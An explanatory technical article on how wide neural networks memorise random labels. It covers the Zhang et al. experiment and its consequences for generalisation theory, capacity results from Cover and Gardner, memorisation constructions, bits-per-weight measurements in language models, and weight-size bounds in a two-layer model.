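# Training wide neural networks on random labels: memorisation, the fall in training error and the interpolation threshold

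## The random-label experiment and the two-layer model

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. It learns from training examples, each an input paired with the answer the network should give, called a label. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the average mismatch between outputs and labels. Usually the aim is for the network to also give the right answer for inputs outside the training examples. But a wide network, meaning one with many units (neurons) in each layer, can learn to reproduce every training label even when the labels are chosen at random, regardless of the inputs.

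Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the memorisation of random labels widely known with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took two standard collections of labelled photographs and replaced every label with a class picked at random. They drew the random labels only once, so a picture of a dog labelled "airplane" had that label on every pass through the data. The smaller collection, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The larger one, ImageNet, has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes.

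On CIFAR-10 they trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, which scan an image with small filters. They also trained two multilayer perceptrons, plainer networks in which each neuron receives every output of the layer before. All of them have between 1.2 and 1.8 million weights, at least 24 for each training image. The training method was stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, and the settings were the ones already in use for the true labels. The results, in per cent and without any added regularisation (devices meant to discourage overfitting), were these:

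| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 10.12 | 82.00 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

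On ImageNet, a full-size Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With the true labels, the same network reached 99.53% training accuracy and 59.80% test accuracy.

The training figures were surprising, but the test figures are what one would expect. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, a model fitted to random labels with k equally likely classes should have an accuracy of no more than 1/k on new examples, because the labels it has seen have no statistical relationship to the ones it has to predict.

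Training error is the average loss on the training examples, and test error is the average loss on fresh examples from the same source. For a classifier, the loss can count mistakes, so that error is one minus accuracy. Interpolation means reaching zero training error. Memorisation means fitting a label that nobody could infer from the other examples. When all labels are random, any training accuracy above chance comes from memorisation, whereas a network that interpolates true labels may have memorised only the atypical examples.

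### Training time and the other randomisations

Zhang and colleagues found that random labels increased total training time by only "a small constant factor". They had expected training to fail to converge or to slow down drastically, because learning is impossible when the labels are random. The loss started to fall later than on true labels, but then fell quickly. They plotted the slowdown for Inception, AlexNet and the one-hidden-layer perceptron on CIFAR-10, on a scale that runs only up to four times the training time for true labels.

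That factor is a little hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10 they cut the learning rate (the size of the steps) by 5% after every pass through the data, so after 50 passes it was about 8% of its initial value. A run that needs more passes therefore takes smaller steps later on, and the number of passes depends on both the difficulty of the labels and the shrinking steps. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) raises this problem and describes a repeat of the comparison on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate, over 300 passes.

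Zhang and colleagues also tested partial corruption, in which each label has a probability p of being replaced by a random class. A random class is correct one time in ten, so p = 0.5 leaves about 55% of the labels correct. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but the test error rose steadily with p to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. Partial corruption differs from pure noise because the network can still learn from the remaining true labels while it memorises the wrong ones.

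Zhang and colleagues also kept the true labels and randomised the images. Applying one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image scrambles the picture but preserves the relation between image and class. A separate shuffle for each image destroys nearly all of that relation, and replacing the images with Gaussian noise destroys all of it. Inception fitted all these training sets too. With separately shuffled pixels or Gaussian noise, the loss even began to fall sooner than with real images under random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart than natural photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give each its own arbitrary label. With real images, the network may have to separate two photographs of similar dogs that look nearly alike because one is labelled "ship" and the other "frog".

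### What the result did to explanations of generalisation

Generalisation is success on new examples, usually measured by the gap between test error and training error. In 2016 theorists usually explained a small gap with an upper bound that grows with the richness of the set of functions the model can express and shrinks with the number of training examples. Neural networks were already a problem for this approach. According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the Alignment Forum, the usual bounds, if roughly tight, would imply that no network with even 100,000 weights could do anything useful on new data. Many theorists hoped to find a better measure of richness under which real trained networks would count as simple.

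When Inception is trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between its training and test accuracy is 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The network, images, training method and settings are the same in both runs, so a measure that has the same value in both cannot explain why only one of them generalises.

Rademacher complexity fails in just this way. For a set of functions H and n inputs, its definition is

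$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i)\right],$$

where each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One draws random signs, looks for the function in H that agrees with them best, and averages over the draws. This is almost a description of the experiment. If H contains a function with outputs ±1 that matches nearly every draw, the value is close to 1, its maximum, and a bound that allows a gap of that size excludes nothing. (Zhang and colleagues ran ten-class problems, but saw no reason for the two-class case to differ.) The kinship is close enough that *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses accuracy on random labels as a practical stand-in for Rademacher complexity. The VC dimension, the largest number of points on which a set of functions can produce every possible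 labelling, runs into the same trouble.

Uniform stability is a property of the training procedure that measures how much the model can change when one training example changes. It is defined as the worst case over all data, including the labels, so it has the same value for true and random labels.

Regularisation did not explain generalisation any better. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images, Inception's test accuracy on true labels dropped only from 89.05% to 85.75%. With weight decay, Inception and the deeper perceptron still fitted the random labels perfectly and the shallow perceptron reached 99.21% training accuracy, but AlexNet failed to converge.

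*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why it is not enough to reply that gradient descent only ever reaches a small and simple part of the set of functions the network could express. Zhang and colleagues call the size of the reachable part the effective capacity. If that part were simple, training error would have to stay close to test error. Random labels force test error up to chance, so training error would have to be high as well. It is near zero, so the reachable part must be rich too.

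The classical theorems remain true, but they give a guarantee only when the set of functions is simple. The argument also groups together all the functions that gradient descent might reach on any labels, although those it reaches on true labels could still be special. Sterkenburg and colleagues note the statistician Mikhail Belkin's point that the experiment does not yet exclude bounds that depend on the data, such as those based on the margin by which a trained model gets its examples right. The experiment does exclude inferring good test performance from good training performance alone. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, sum up the lesson by saying that we can infer "nothing at all" about test performance from training performance alone.

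### A network simple enough to calculate with

An image classifier with over a million weights and a dataset of photographs is too complicated for exact theory. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, cite the random-label experiment as a classic and study its counterpart in a much plainer network:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i, x\rangle).$$

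The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the m hidden neurons has its own first-layer weights w_i, also d numbers, and computes the weighted sum ⟨w_i, x⟩. It applies a fixed nonlinear activation function σ (unrelated to the random signs above) to that sum and multiplies the result by its second-layer weight a_i. The network's output is the average of these products over all m neurons. Montanari and Urbani hold each w_i at length one throughout training, so only the second-layer weights can grow.

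The inputs are Gaussian noise. So are the labels: each y_i is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation τ. These are pure-noise labels in the sense of the experiment, with numbers in place of classes, and the inputs resemble the experiment's Gaussian images. The training error is half the mean squared error,

$$\hat{R}_n = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - f(x_i)\right)^2,$$

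and the test error is the expected value of the same half-square on a fresh example.

The baseline is the null model, which outputs zero for every input. Its error is τ²/2, or 0.5 when τ = 1, because the average of y² is τ². No predictor has a lower test error on pure noise, so the null model is the equivalent of guessing in classification. In a large sample, a training error below τ²/2 is a sign that the network has begun to memorise.

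Gradient flow replaces the steps of ordinary gradient descent with continuous motion. If the step size is η, then k steps correspond to a time kη, and gradient flow is the limit as η goes to zero:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{n}{d}\,P\,\nabla \hat{R}_n(\theta).$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, and P is the projection that keeps the first-layer vectors at length one. The factor n/d rescales time without changing the path the weights follow. Montanari and Urbani state all durations in this rescaled time, one unit of which equals n/d units of the ordinary time kη.

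Their theory varies the width m, the load α and the initial scale a(0). The load is the number of training examples per first-layer weight,

$$\alpha = \frac{n}{md},$$

so a smaller load means a more overparameterised network. Take inputs with d = 100 numbers and a network of m = 1,000 neurons. It has md = 100,000 first-layer weights and 1,000 second-layer weights. At a load of α = 0.3 the training set contains n = 0.3 × 100,000 = 30,000 examples, and the factor n/d is 300. For comparison, the one-hidden-layer perceptron in the CIFAR-10 experiment had 512 neurons and inputs of 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers, which gives a load of about 0.04. The comparison is rough, since that network chose between ten classes and the model here fits a single number, but it places the experiment well on the overparameterised side.

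Montanari and Urbani usually hold α fixed as they make the network wider, so the training set grows with the network. In the example, doubling the width to 2,000 neurons brings the number of random labels to 60,000. In this setting, a claim that wider networks take longer to fit noise is about networks with the same number of examples per weight, not networks trained on the same dataset.

The second-layer weights all start at the same value, the initial scale a(0), while the first-layer vectors start in random directions. The output is an average over the m neurons. Montanari and Urbani choose an activation whose mean over Gaussian inputs is zero, so the neurons' contributions largely cancel at the start and the output is typically of order a(0)/√m. Under mean-field initialisation, a(0) does not depend on m. With a(0) = 1 and 1,000 neurons, the initial outputs are of order 0.03, close to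 the null model. Under lazy initialisation, a(0) is proportional to √m, for instance about 32 for the same network, so the initial outputs are of order one. It is called "lazy" because, with such large second-layer weights, a tiny movement of the first-layer weights is enough to change the output considerably.

When a network reached zero training error in the 2016 experiments, this proved at once that weights fitting the labels exist, that gradient descent found them, and that it had enough time. Failures are much harder to interpret. Inception stopped at 95.20% accuracy on ImageNet's random labels, and Zhang and colleagues thought that different settings would probably have closed the gap. AlexNet with weight decay did not converge, and they did not settle why. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that an LSTM (a network for sequences) failed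 to memorise its random labels in 200 passes. It suggests that the network had too little capacity, but a training curve alone cannot rule out that gradient descent got stuck or needed more time. In the two-layer model, one can study separately how m, α and a(0) affect whether any weights fit all the labels, whether gradient descent reaches such weights from its starting point, and how long it takes.

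## How many random labels a network can store

Training can fit a set of labels only if some setting of the weights fits them. Whether such a setting exists depends only on the architecture, the inputs and the labels, and for the simplest architecture, a single linear unit, there is an exact answer. A unit with d weights classifies an input x by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, so the boundary between its two classes is a hyperplane, a flat surface through the origin. If each of n points gets a random sign, the unit can fit the signs only when some such hyperplane separates the plus points from the minus points.

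### One linear unit

Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, extended earlier results by Winder and others into a general rule: d adjustable weights can separate about 2d points. The rule rests on a count. There are 2ⁿ ways to put signs on n points, and the number of them that a hyperplane can produce is

$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

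The formula holds wherever the points lie, provided they are in general position, which here means that any d or fewer are linearly independent. Gaussian points satisfy this with probability one.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Every labelling that a hyperplane can produce on n points extends to at least one labelling of n + 1 points. It extends to two if one of the hyperplanes that produce it passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts that point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so C(n, d − 1) labellings extend in two ways. Hence

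$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1).$$

This is the addition rule behind Pascal's triangle. A single point can take either sign, so C(1, d) = 2, and the formula follows.

Dividing C(n, d) by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a hyperplane can fit a random labelling of n points. This equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When d = 10, the probability is 1 for 10 points, because 9 tosses cannot give more than 9 heads. It is exactly 1/2 for 20 points, because 19 tosses are as likely to give at most 9 heads as at least 10. For 30 points, it is about 3%, the probability of at most 9 heads in 29 tosses.

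The drop becomes steep with more weights. A unit with 1,000 weights can fit almost every random labelling of 1,800 points, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 points. This steepness is why it makes sense to speak of a capacity of 2 labels per weight even though the labels are random.

Cover's rule also applies to curved surfaces, as long as the adjustable weights enter linearly. For example, if the first layer of a two-layer network is frozen at random values, the outputs of the m hidden neurons act as inputs to a linear unit, so the network can fit about 2m random signs.

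In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner extended the result to classification with a margin. Here ⟨w, x⟩ must have the right sign and also differ from zero by at least κ, with w at length one. For Gaussian inputs the capacity, in labels per weight, is

$$\alpha_c(\kappa) = \left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-t^2/2}\,(t+\kappa)^2\right]^{-1}.$$

At κ = 0 the integral is 1/2, which gives a capacity of 2, the same as Cover's value. At κ = 1 the capacity is only about 0.52. Gardner's method was as important as the formula. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex* (2024) explains that the method is based on the volume of all normalised weight vectors that separate the points. Each new example cuts away part of that volume, and capacity is the load at which nothing remains. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) points out that the method also gives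 the typical number of networks that make a given number of errors, and how similar different solutions are. It can also be applied to networks for which nobody has a counting formula.

### Explicit constructions for networks

A network with hidden neurons can use several hyperplanes to separate the classes. Baum's construction, in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988), uses threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose that no hyperplane, through the origin or not, contains more than d of the n points. Any d points then lie on a hyperplane that misses all the others. Two parallel hyperplanes, one just on each side of it, enclose only those d points, and two hidden units can detect whether an input lies between them. The smaller of the two classes has at most n/2 points, so splitting it into groups of d and using two units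 for each group takes about n/d hidden units. Earlier constructions needed n − 1 hidden units, and no network of this type smaller than Baum's can fit every labelling.

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each, so n/d is about 21.3. If the images are in general position, 22 hidden threshold units could therefore fit any two-class labelling of them. Zhang and colleagues trained a one-hidden-layer perceptron with 512 neurons, though it had to distinguish ten classes.

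Baum's network has about n/d units with d weights each, so it stores roughly one label per weight. Threshold networks cannot do much better, even with many layers. Maass recalls in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* that a threshold network with w weights has a VC dimension of at most order w log w, and proves that some networks of depth three or more reach this order. The number of labels per weight can therefore grow no faster than log w.

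Zhang and colleagues gave a construction that fits arbitrary real numbers as well as classes. It uses the ReLU activation, max(z, 0), and a network of the form

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{\langle a,x\rangle - b_j,\,0\}.$$

All n neurons share the direction a, which takes d weights. The thresholds b_j and output weights w_j add n parameters each, for a total of 2n + d.

The first step is to project the inputs onto a line. If the inputs are distinct, almost any direction a gives n distinct numbers t_i = ⟨a, x_i⟩. We number them from left to right and put one threshold just before each, so that b_1 < t_1 < b_2 < t_2 < … < b_n < t_n. Neuron j then outputs zero on every point to the left of its threshold. If A is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the output of neuron j on point i, every entry above the diagonal is zero and the diagonal entries t_i − b_i are positive. A triangular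 matrix with no zero on its diagonal is invertible, so Aw = y has a solution for any labels y.

The equations can be solved one at a time, from left to right. Suppose the three points are at 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and labels +1, −1 and +1. Only the first neuron is active at the first point, so 0.5w_1 = 1 and w_1 = 2. At the second point 1.5w_1 + 0.5w_2 = −1, which gives w_2 = −8. At the third point 2.5w_1 + 1.5w_2 + 0.5w_3 = 1, which gives w_3 = 16. Each neuron corrects the output at its own point without changing the output at the points already fitted. The resulting function zigzags along one direction of the input space and is constant in every direction perpendicular to it.

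An earlier construction by Livni and colleagues needed on the order of dn weights. The 2n + d construction needs far fewer, but its hidden layer is n neurons wide. Zhang and colleagues also describe a deeper, narrower version. It divides the line into k segments, uses one layer of about n/k neurons for each segment, and adds a small circuit that selects the output for the segment containing the input.

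For Gaussian labels, one cannot reduce the number of weights much further. With fewer than n weights, the outputs that a ReLU network or a network with a smooth activation can produce on the n inputs form a set of zero volume in n-dimensional space, and random Gaussian labels fall outside this set with probability one. The two-layer model of Montanari and Urbani has md free parameters, with m(d − 1) in the first layer, where each weight vector has length one, and m in the second. It therefore cannot interpolate Gaussian labels at a load above 1.

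Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, show the same limit in a network with a frozen random first layer. They fitted numeric labels for two classes, frogs and trucks, on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The training error reached zero once the second layer had 100 weights. Cover's rule allows twice as many labels per weight because only the sign of each output has to be correct.

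### Fewer weights than labels

Deep ReLU networks can memorise n class labels with far fewer than n weights. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that about √n weights are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the data points are not too close together. Known bounds on the VC dimension rule out substantially fewer.

The saving comes from storing the labels of a group of points as the binary digits of a single weight. ReLU layers can then shift this number and remove its leading digits, one step at a time, until they reach the digit for the input. Threshold units cannot do this, because each outputs only a 0 or a 1.

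A thousand weights can store a million random binary labels only if each weight is very precise. The labels carry a million bits of information, whereas a thousand ordinary 32-bit weights hold only 32,000 bits, so each weight would need about a thousand bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that such long weights are both necessary and sufficient whenever the number of weights grows more slowly than the number of labels. On ordinary hardware, where the number of bits per weight is fixed, capacity can therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of weights.

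The saving also requires depth. With at most L layers, the construction by Vardi and colleagues needs about n/L weights, so a network with a fixed small number of layers still needs on the order of n weights. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) derives the trade-off between width W and depth L. Under suitable conditions on the distances between inputs and the number of classes, W²L² must be of order n. Such a network has roughly W²L weights, which is again about n/L. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a shallow network would need to be 1,000 neurons wide to store a million labels, with about a million weights, while a narrow network would need 1,000 layers but only about a thousand weights.

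The distance between points matters because the network must distinguish them before it can assign their labels. In the 2026 bound, the required W²L² grows with the logarithms of the number of classes and of 1/δ, where δ is the smallest distance between two points. If the points can be arbitrarily close together, the saving disappears. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a network able to produce every labelling of every set of k points in general position needs at least (k − 1)/2 weights, a result cited in *Memorization With Neural Nets* (2023).

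### The satisfiability transition in wide two-layer networks

An explicit construction gives only a lower bound on capacity. Gardner's volume method can give the capacity itself, but the calculation is much harder for networks with hidden neurons. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2024), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, did this calculation for the tree committee machine, a two-layer network in which each hidden neuron sees a separate block of the input. The inputs are Gaussian and the labels are random signs. The second-layer weights are fixed, and each hidden neuron's first-layer weight vector has a fixed length. The number of hidden neurons is very large, but still small compared with the number of inputs.

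As the load rises in such a network, the problem changes abruptly from satisfiable (some weights fit all the labels) to unsatisfiable (none do). To find where, one computes the average logarithm of the volume of solutions. This depends on the overlaps between solutions, meaning how similar two weight settings drawn at random from the solutions tend to be. The simplest assumption is that all pairs have the same overlap. For ReLU this is correct only up to a load of about 1.72. Above that load the solutions form a hierarchy, with groups inside groups, and the overlap takes a whole range of values. Older estimates allowed for one overlap or two. Annesi and colleagues allowed for the full range, which they approximated numerically with 100 levels. The capacities, in labels per first-layer weight, are:

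| Activation | One overlap | Two overlaps | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| tanh | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| swish | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |

Erf is an S-shaped function like tanh, and swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. The simplest assumption overestimates the ReLU capacity by about 11%, while allowing two overlaps gives a value within 1% of the final one. The calculation is "exact" only in the physicist's sense, because the replica method behind it is not a rigorous proof in this setting, and Annesi and colleagues find the transition by extrapolating an unproved scaling law.

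The hidden layer adds little capacity per weight. A linear unit stores 2 labels per weight, and an infinitely wide layer of nonlinear neurons stores between 2.3 and 2.65. Replica calculations for fully connected two-layer networks also give a finite capacity per weight as the width goes to infinity. A wider network therefore stores more random labels mainly because it has more weights.

### Bits per weight in language models

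A random sign carries one bit, so these capacities are also numbers of bits per weight and can be compared with measurements on much larger networks. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models with the GPT-2 architecture on random strings. A language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704.

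If a model assigns a string probability p, the string can be encoded in −log₂ p bits. Before training, the average code length is at least 704 bits. If training reduces a string's code length from 704 bits to 100, the model has stored 604 bits of that string. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over the training set and repeated this with larger and larger sets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took its maximum as the model's capacity.

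Across models with one to eight layers, capacity was nearly proportional to the number of weights. Models stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight when trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9%. The largest model in the paper's table of capacities, with 6.86 million weights, stored 25.1 million bits at 16-bit precision, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings.

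These figures depend on gradient descent as well as on the architecture, and Morris and colleagues call them only lower bounds on what the weights could hold. For one model, the total on the two largest training sets was still well below the plateau when training ended, and the researchers expected it to keep rising with more training.

A similar measurement on adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged, shows that a low reading can be misleading. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per adapter weight on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. That reading came from the largest dataset, with 6,400 strings, so the true capacity may be higher. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest dataset gave a reading of zero, although training had reduced the code length of unseen random strings from 1,068 to about 840 bits as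 the adapter learned the overall statistics of random tokens. The reading was zero because the method counts only reductions below 704 bits, and no training string reached that level within 16,000 steps.

The figure of 3.6 bits per weight does not hold for all networks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on random labels in 96 training runs. The stored information again grew roughly in a straight line with the number of weights, but by only 0.78 bits per weight. This gap may not reflect a difference in how much the weights could hold, because the models were tiny (the smallest stored at most about 4,900 bits) and the task and training also differed. Measurements on image networks trained with random labels also depend on both the network's capacity and how it was trained.

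### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The linear unit's set of solutions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two solutions is also a solution, and simple algorithms can find one all the way up to capacity. This is no longer true with a nonlinear hidden layer. Annesi and colleagues ran gradient descent on ReLU tree committee machines with 100 hidden neurons and up to 4,000 weights, for up to 100,000 passes through the data. It stopped finding solutions at loads clearly below 2.65, and the drop in success became sharper as the networks grew. It is not known whether a better algorithm could close the gap. The load at which gradient descent fails is a separate threshold from capacity, and it can depend on the starting weights and the training method.

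In some models, algorithms may fail to find solutions at almost every load where solutions exist. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) studies a unit whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose output flips back and forth as the weighted sum increases. When the flips are very frequent, solutions exist up to a load of 1, the highest possible for any unit with such weights, because d weights have only 2^d settings. Yet at every load above zero the solutions have an "overlap gap": in any large enough group of them, some pairs must be either very close together or far apart. Mathematicians have proved that such gaps defeat a broad class of algorithms, those whose answer changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Benedetti and colleagues take this as a sign that typical instances are hard to solve even at small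 loads. The example suggests that a proof that solutions exist does not guarantee that an algorithm can find them, but it does not predict how ordinary networks behave, because gradient descent does not apply directly to weights of ±1.

*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* leaves open whether gradient descent can find networks about as small as the deep constructions with few weights. The 2n + d construction is easy to compute, since one only has to sort the points and solve a triangular system, but it would need 50,000 hidden neurons for the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Stochastic gradient descent fitted all the random labels with three layers of 512 neurons, so it must have found weights of a quite different kind.

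## How large the weights must be to fit noise

The capacities above depend mostly on how many weights a network has, but the size of the weights matters too. In the three-point example of the ReLU construction, even labels of size 1 needed output weights of 2, −8 and 16. If the weights have to stay small, a network with many weights can still fail to fit its labels.

With m = 100 neurons, inputs of d = 100 numbers and a load of 0.3, the two-layer model of Montanari and Urbani has 10,000 first-layer weights and only 3,000 random labels to fit. Yet if all its second-layer weights stay at 1 and it uses an ordinary activation function, no choice of first-layer weights can fit Gaussian labels with standard deviation τ = 1.

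### The correlation that a fit requires

Gaussian complexity measures how closely the functions in a set F can follow noise. Its definition is

$$\mathcal{G}_n(F) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f \in F}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i f(x_i)\right],$$

where the g_i are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation one. This is Rademacher complexity with Gaussian numbers in place of random signs. A set that contains a single function has complexity zero, because the noise is as likely to go against that function as with it. The complexity grows as the set offers more functions to choose from after seeing the noise. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, note that the two measures never differ by more than a constant and a factor of ln n.

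Pure-noise labels have the form y_i = τg_i. If a function f interpolates them, then f(x_i) = τg_i for every example, and its correlation with the noise is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i f(x_i) = \tau\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i^2 \approx \tau.$$

The average of g_i² is close to 1, with a typical deviation of √(2/n), or about 2.6% for 3,000 labels. So if F contains an interpolating function for nearly every draw of the noise, the best correlation is nearly always at least about τ, which means the complexity of F must be at least about τ.

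Even a partial fit needs a good deal of correlation. Suppose that f only halves the squared error of the null model. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, use the inequality

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y\|^2 \;\ge\; \|y - f\|^2 \;\ge\; \|y\|^2 - 2\langle y, f\rangle,$$

which gives ⟨y, f⟩ ≥ ‖y‖²/4. For Gaussian labels, this means a correlation with the noise of at least about τ/4. A network whose complexity is far below τ therefore cannot even get halfway to interpolation.

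### Bartlett's bound

The next step is to bound the complexity of a two-layer network by the size of its weights. In the two-layer model, the correlation with the noise is an average over neurons:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i f(x_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\sigma(\langle w_j, x_i\rangle)\right].$$

The bracket is the correlation of neuron j alone with the noise. The size of the whole expression is at most the mean of |a_j| times the largest absolute value of any bracket. For a given mean of |a_j|, a thousand neurons can correlate with the noise no better than a thousand copies of the best single neuron, so the bound does not depend on the width.

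What remains is to find how well one neuron can do. Let L be the steepest slope of the activation function. A standard comparison theorem for Gaussian processes shows that, up to a small constant factor, the neuron can do at most L times as well as the plain linear function ⟨w, x⟩. We can absorb the constant into L. With w at length one, the best linear function points along the vector Σg_i x_i, and its correlation is the length of that vector divided by n. Each Gaussian input has a squared length of about d, and the cross terms average out, so the vector has length about √(nd). The correlation is therefore about √(d/n), and

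$$\mathcal{G}_n \le L\cdot\overline{|a|}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where the bar denotes the mean over neurons. Interpolation needs a complexity of at least τ, and n/d = αm, so

$$\overline{|a|} \;\ge\; \frac{\tau}{L}\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}} \;=\; \frac{\tau}{L}\sqrt{\alpha m}.$$

Montanari and Urbani attribute the bound to the statistician Peter Bartlett. In 1996 Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, stated it for a different measure, the fat-shattering dimension. This is the largest number of points on which a set of functions can produce every pattern of ups and downs, with each value at least κ above or below a reference level for that point. If the output weights have absolute values that sum to at most A, the dimension is at most of order A²d/κ², up to logarithms, however many hidden neurons the network has. Fitting n random labels of size κ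 thus needs A to be at least of order κ√(n/d), which is the same scaling. (In the two-layer model, where the output is an average, A corresponds to the mean of |a_j|.)

With τ = L = 1 and a load of 0.3, a network of width 100 has n/d = 30, so the mean size of its second-layer weights must be at least √30, about 5.5. At width 1,000, n/d is 300 and the minimum is about 17.3. In terms of the scaled size γ = a/√m, the minimum is √0.3, about 0.55, at every width. Mean-field initialisation at a(0) = 1 gives γ = 0.1 at width 100 and about 0.03 at width 1,000, both below the minimum. Gradient flow then has to enlarge the second-layer weights before it can interpolate, which takes time. Lazy initialisation at a(0) = √m gives γ = 1, which is already above the minimum.

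The minimum weight size grows with width only because the training set grows too. For a fixed set of 30,000 examples in 100 dimensions, it is 17.3 whether the network has 1,000 neurons or 100,000, so adding neurons does not let the network fit noise with smaller weights.

Montanari and Urbani checked this by solving their equations for training with every second-layer weight held at 1 and τ = 1. The bound then requires n/d to be at most L², which does not depend on width. They found that gradient flow fits the noise only when n/d is below a threshold, which levels off at about 1.18 as the network gets wider. At width 100 and load 0.3, the training set is about 25 times too large for gradient flow to fit the noise.

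*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) extends the argument to deeper networks by applying the best-neuron step to one layer after another. If the absolute values of the weights into each neuron sum to at most B, each layer multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 2B. For D layers and inputs of length one, the complexity is at most (2B)^D/√n. To fit 50,000 random signs, (2B)^D must therefore be at least √50,000, about 224. B must then be at least 7.5 with two layers, but only 1.9 with four.

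### What the condition leaves open

The condition on the second-layer weights depends on holding each first-layer vector at length one. With ReLU, one can double w_j and halve a_j without changing the output, so if the first layer were free, the second-layer weights could be as small as one likes. Bubeck and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the total weight

$$W(f) = \sum_{j} |a_j|\sqrt{\|w_j\|^2 + b_j^2},$$

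where b_j is the neuron's threshold and the output is a plain sum over neurons. They prove that for random signs on inputs of length one, merely halving the squared error requires a total weight of at least √n/(8L). Gaussian inputs are longer by a factor of about √d, so this agrees with the √(n/d) above apart from the 1/8.

With a bounded activation such as tanh, a larger w_j makes the neuron's response steeper, but its output still cannot exceed 1. Bartlett's 1996 bound for two-layer networks of bounded sigmoid units therefore does not require the hidden weights to be bounded. To fit noise, such a network needs large output weights, up to logarithmic factors, however large its hidden weights are.

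The condition is also far from sufficient. A single neuron with a second-layer weight of 1,000, given 1,000 examples in 10 dimensions, has a complexity of order 100, well above τ = 1. But it has only about ten adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit 1,000 Gaussian labels. High complexity means only that some function the network can represent correlates well with the noise, which is a much weaker property than matching every label.

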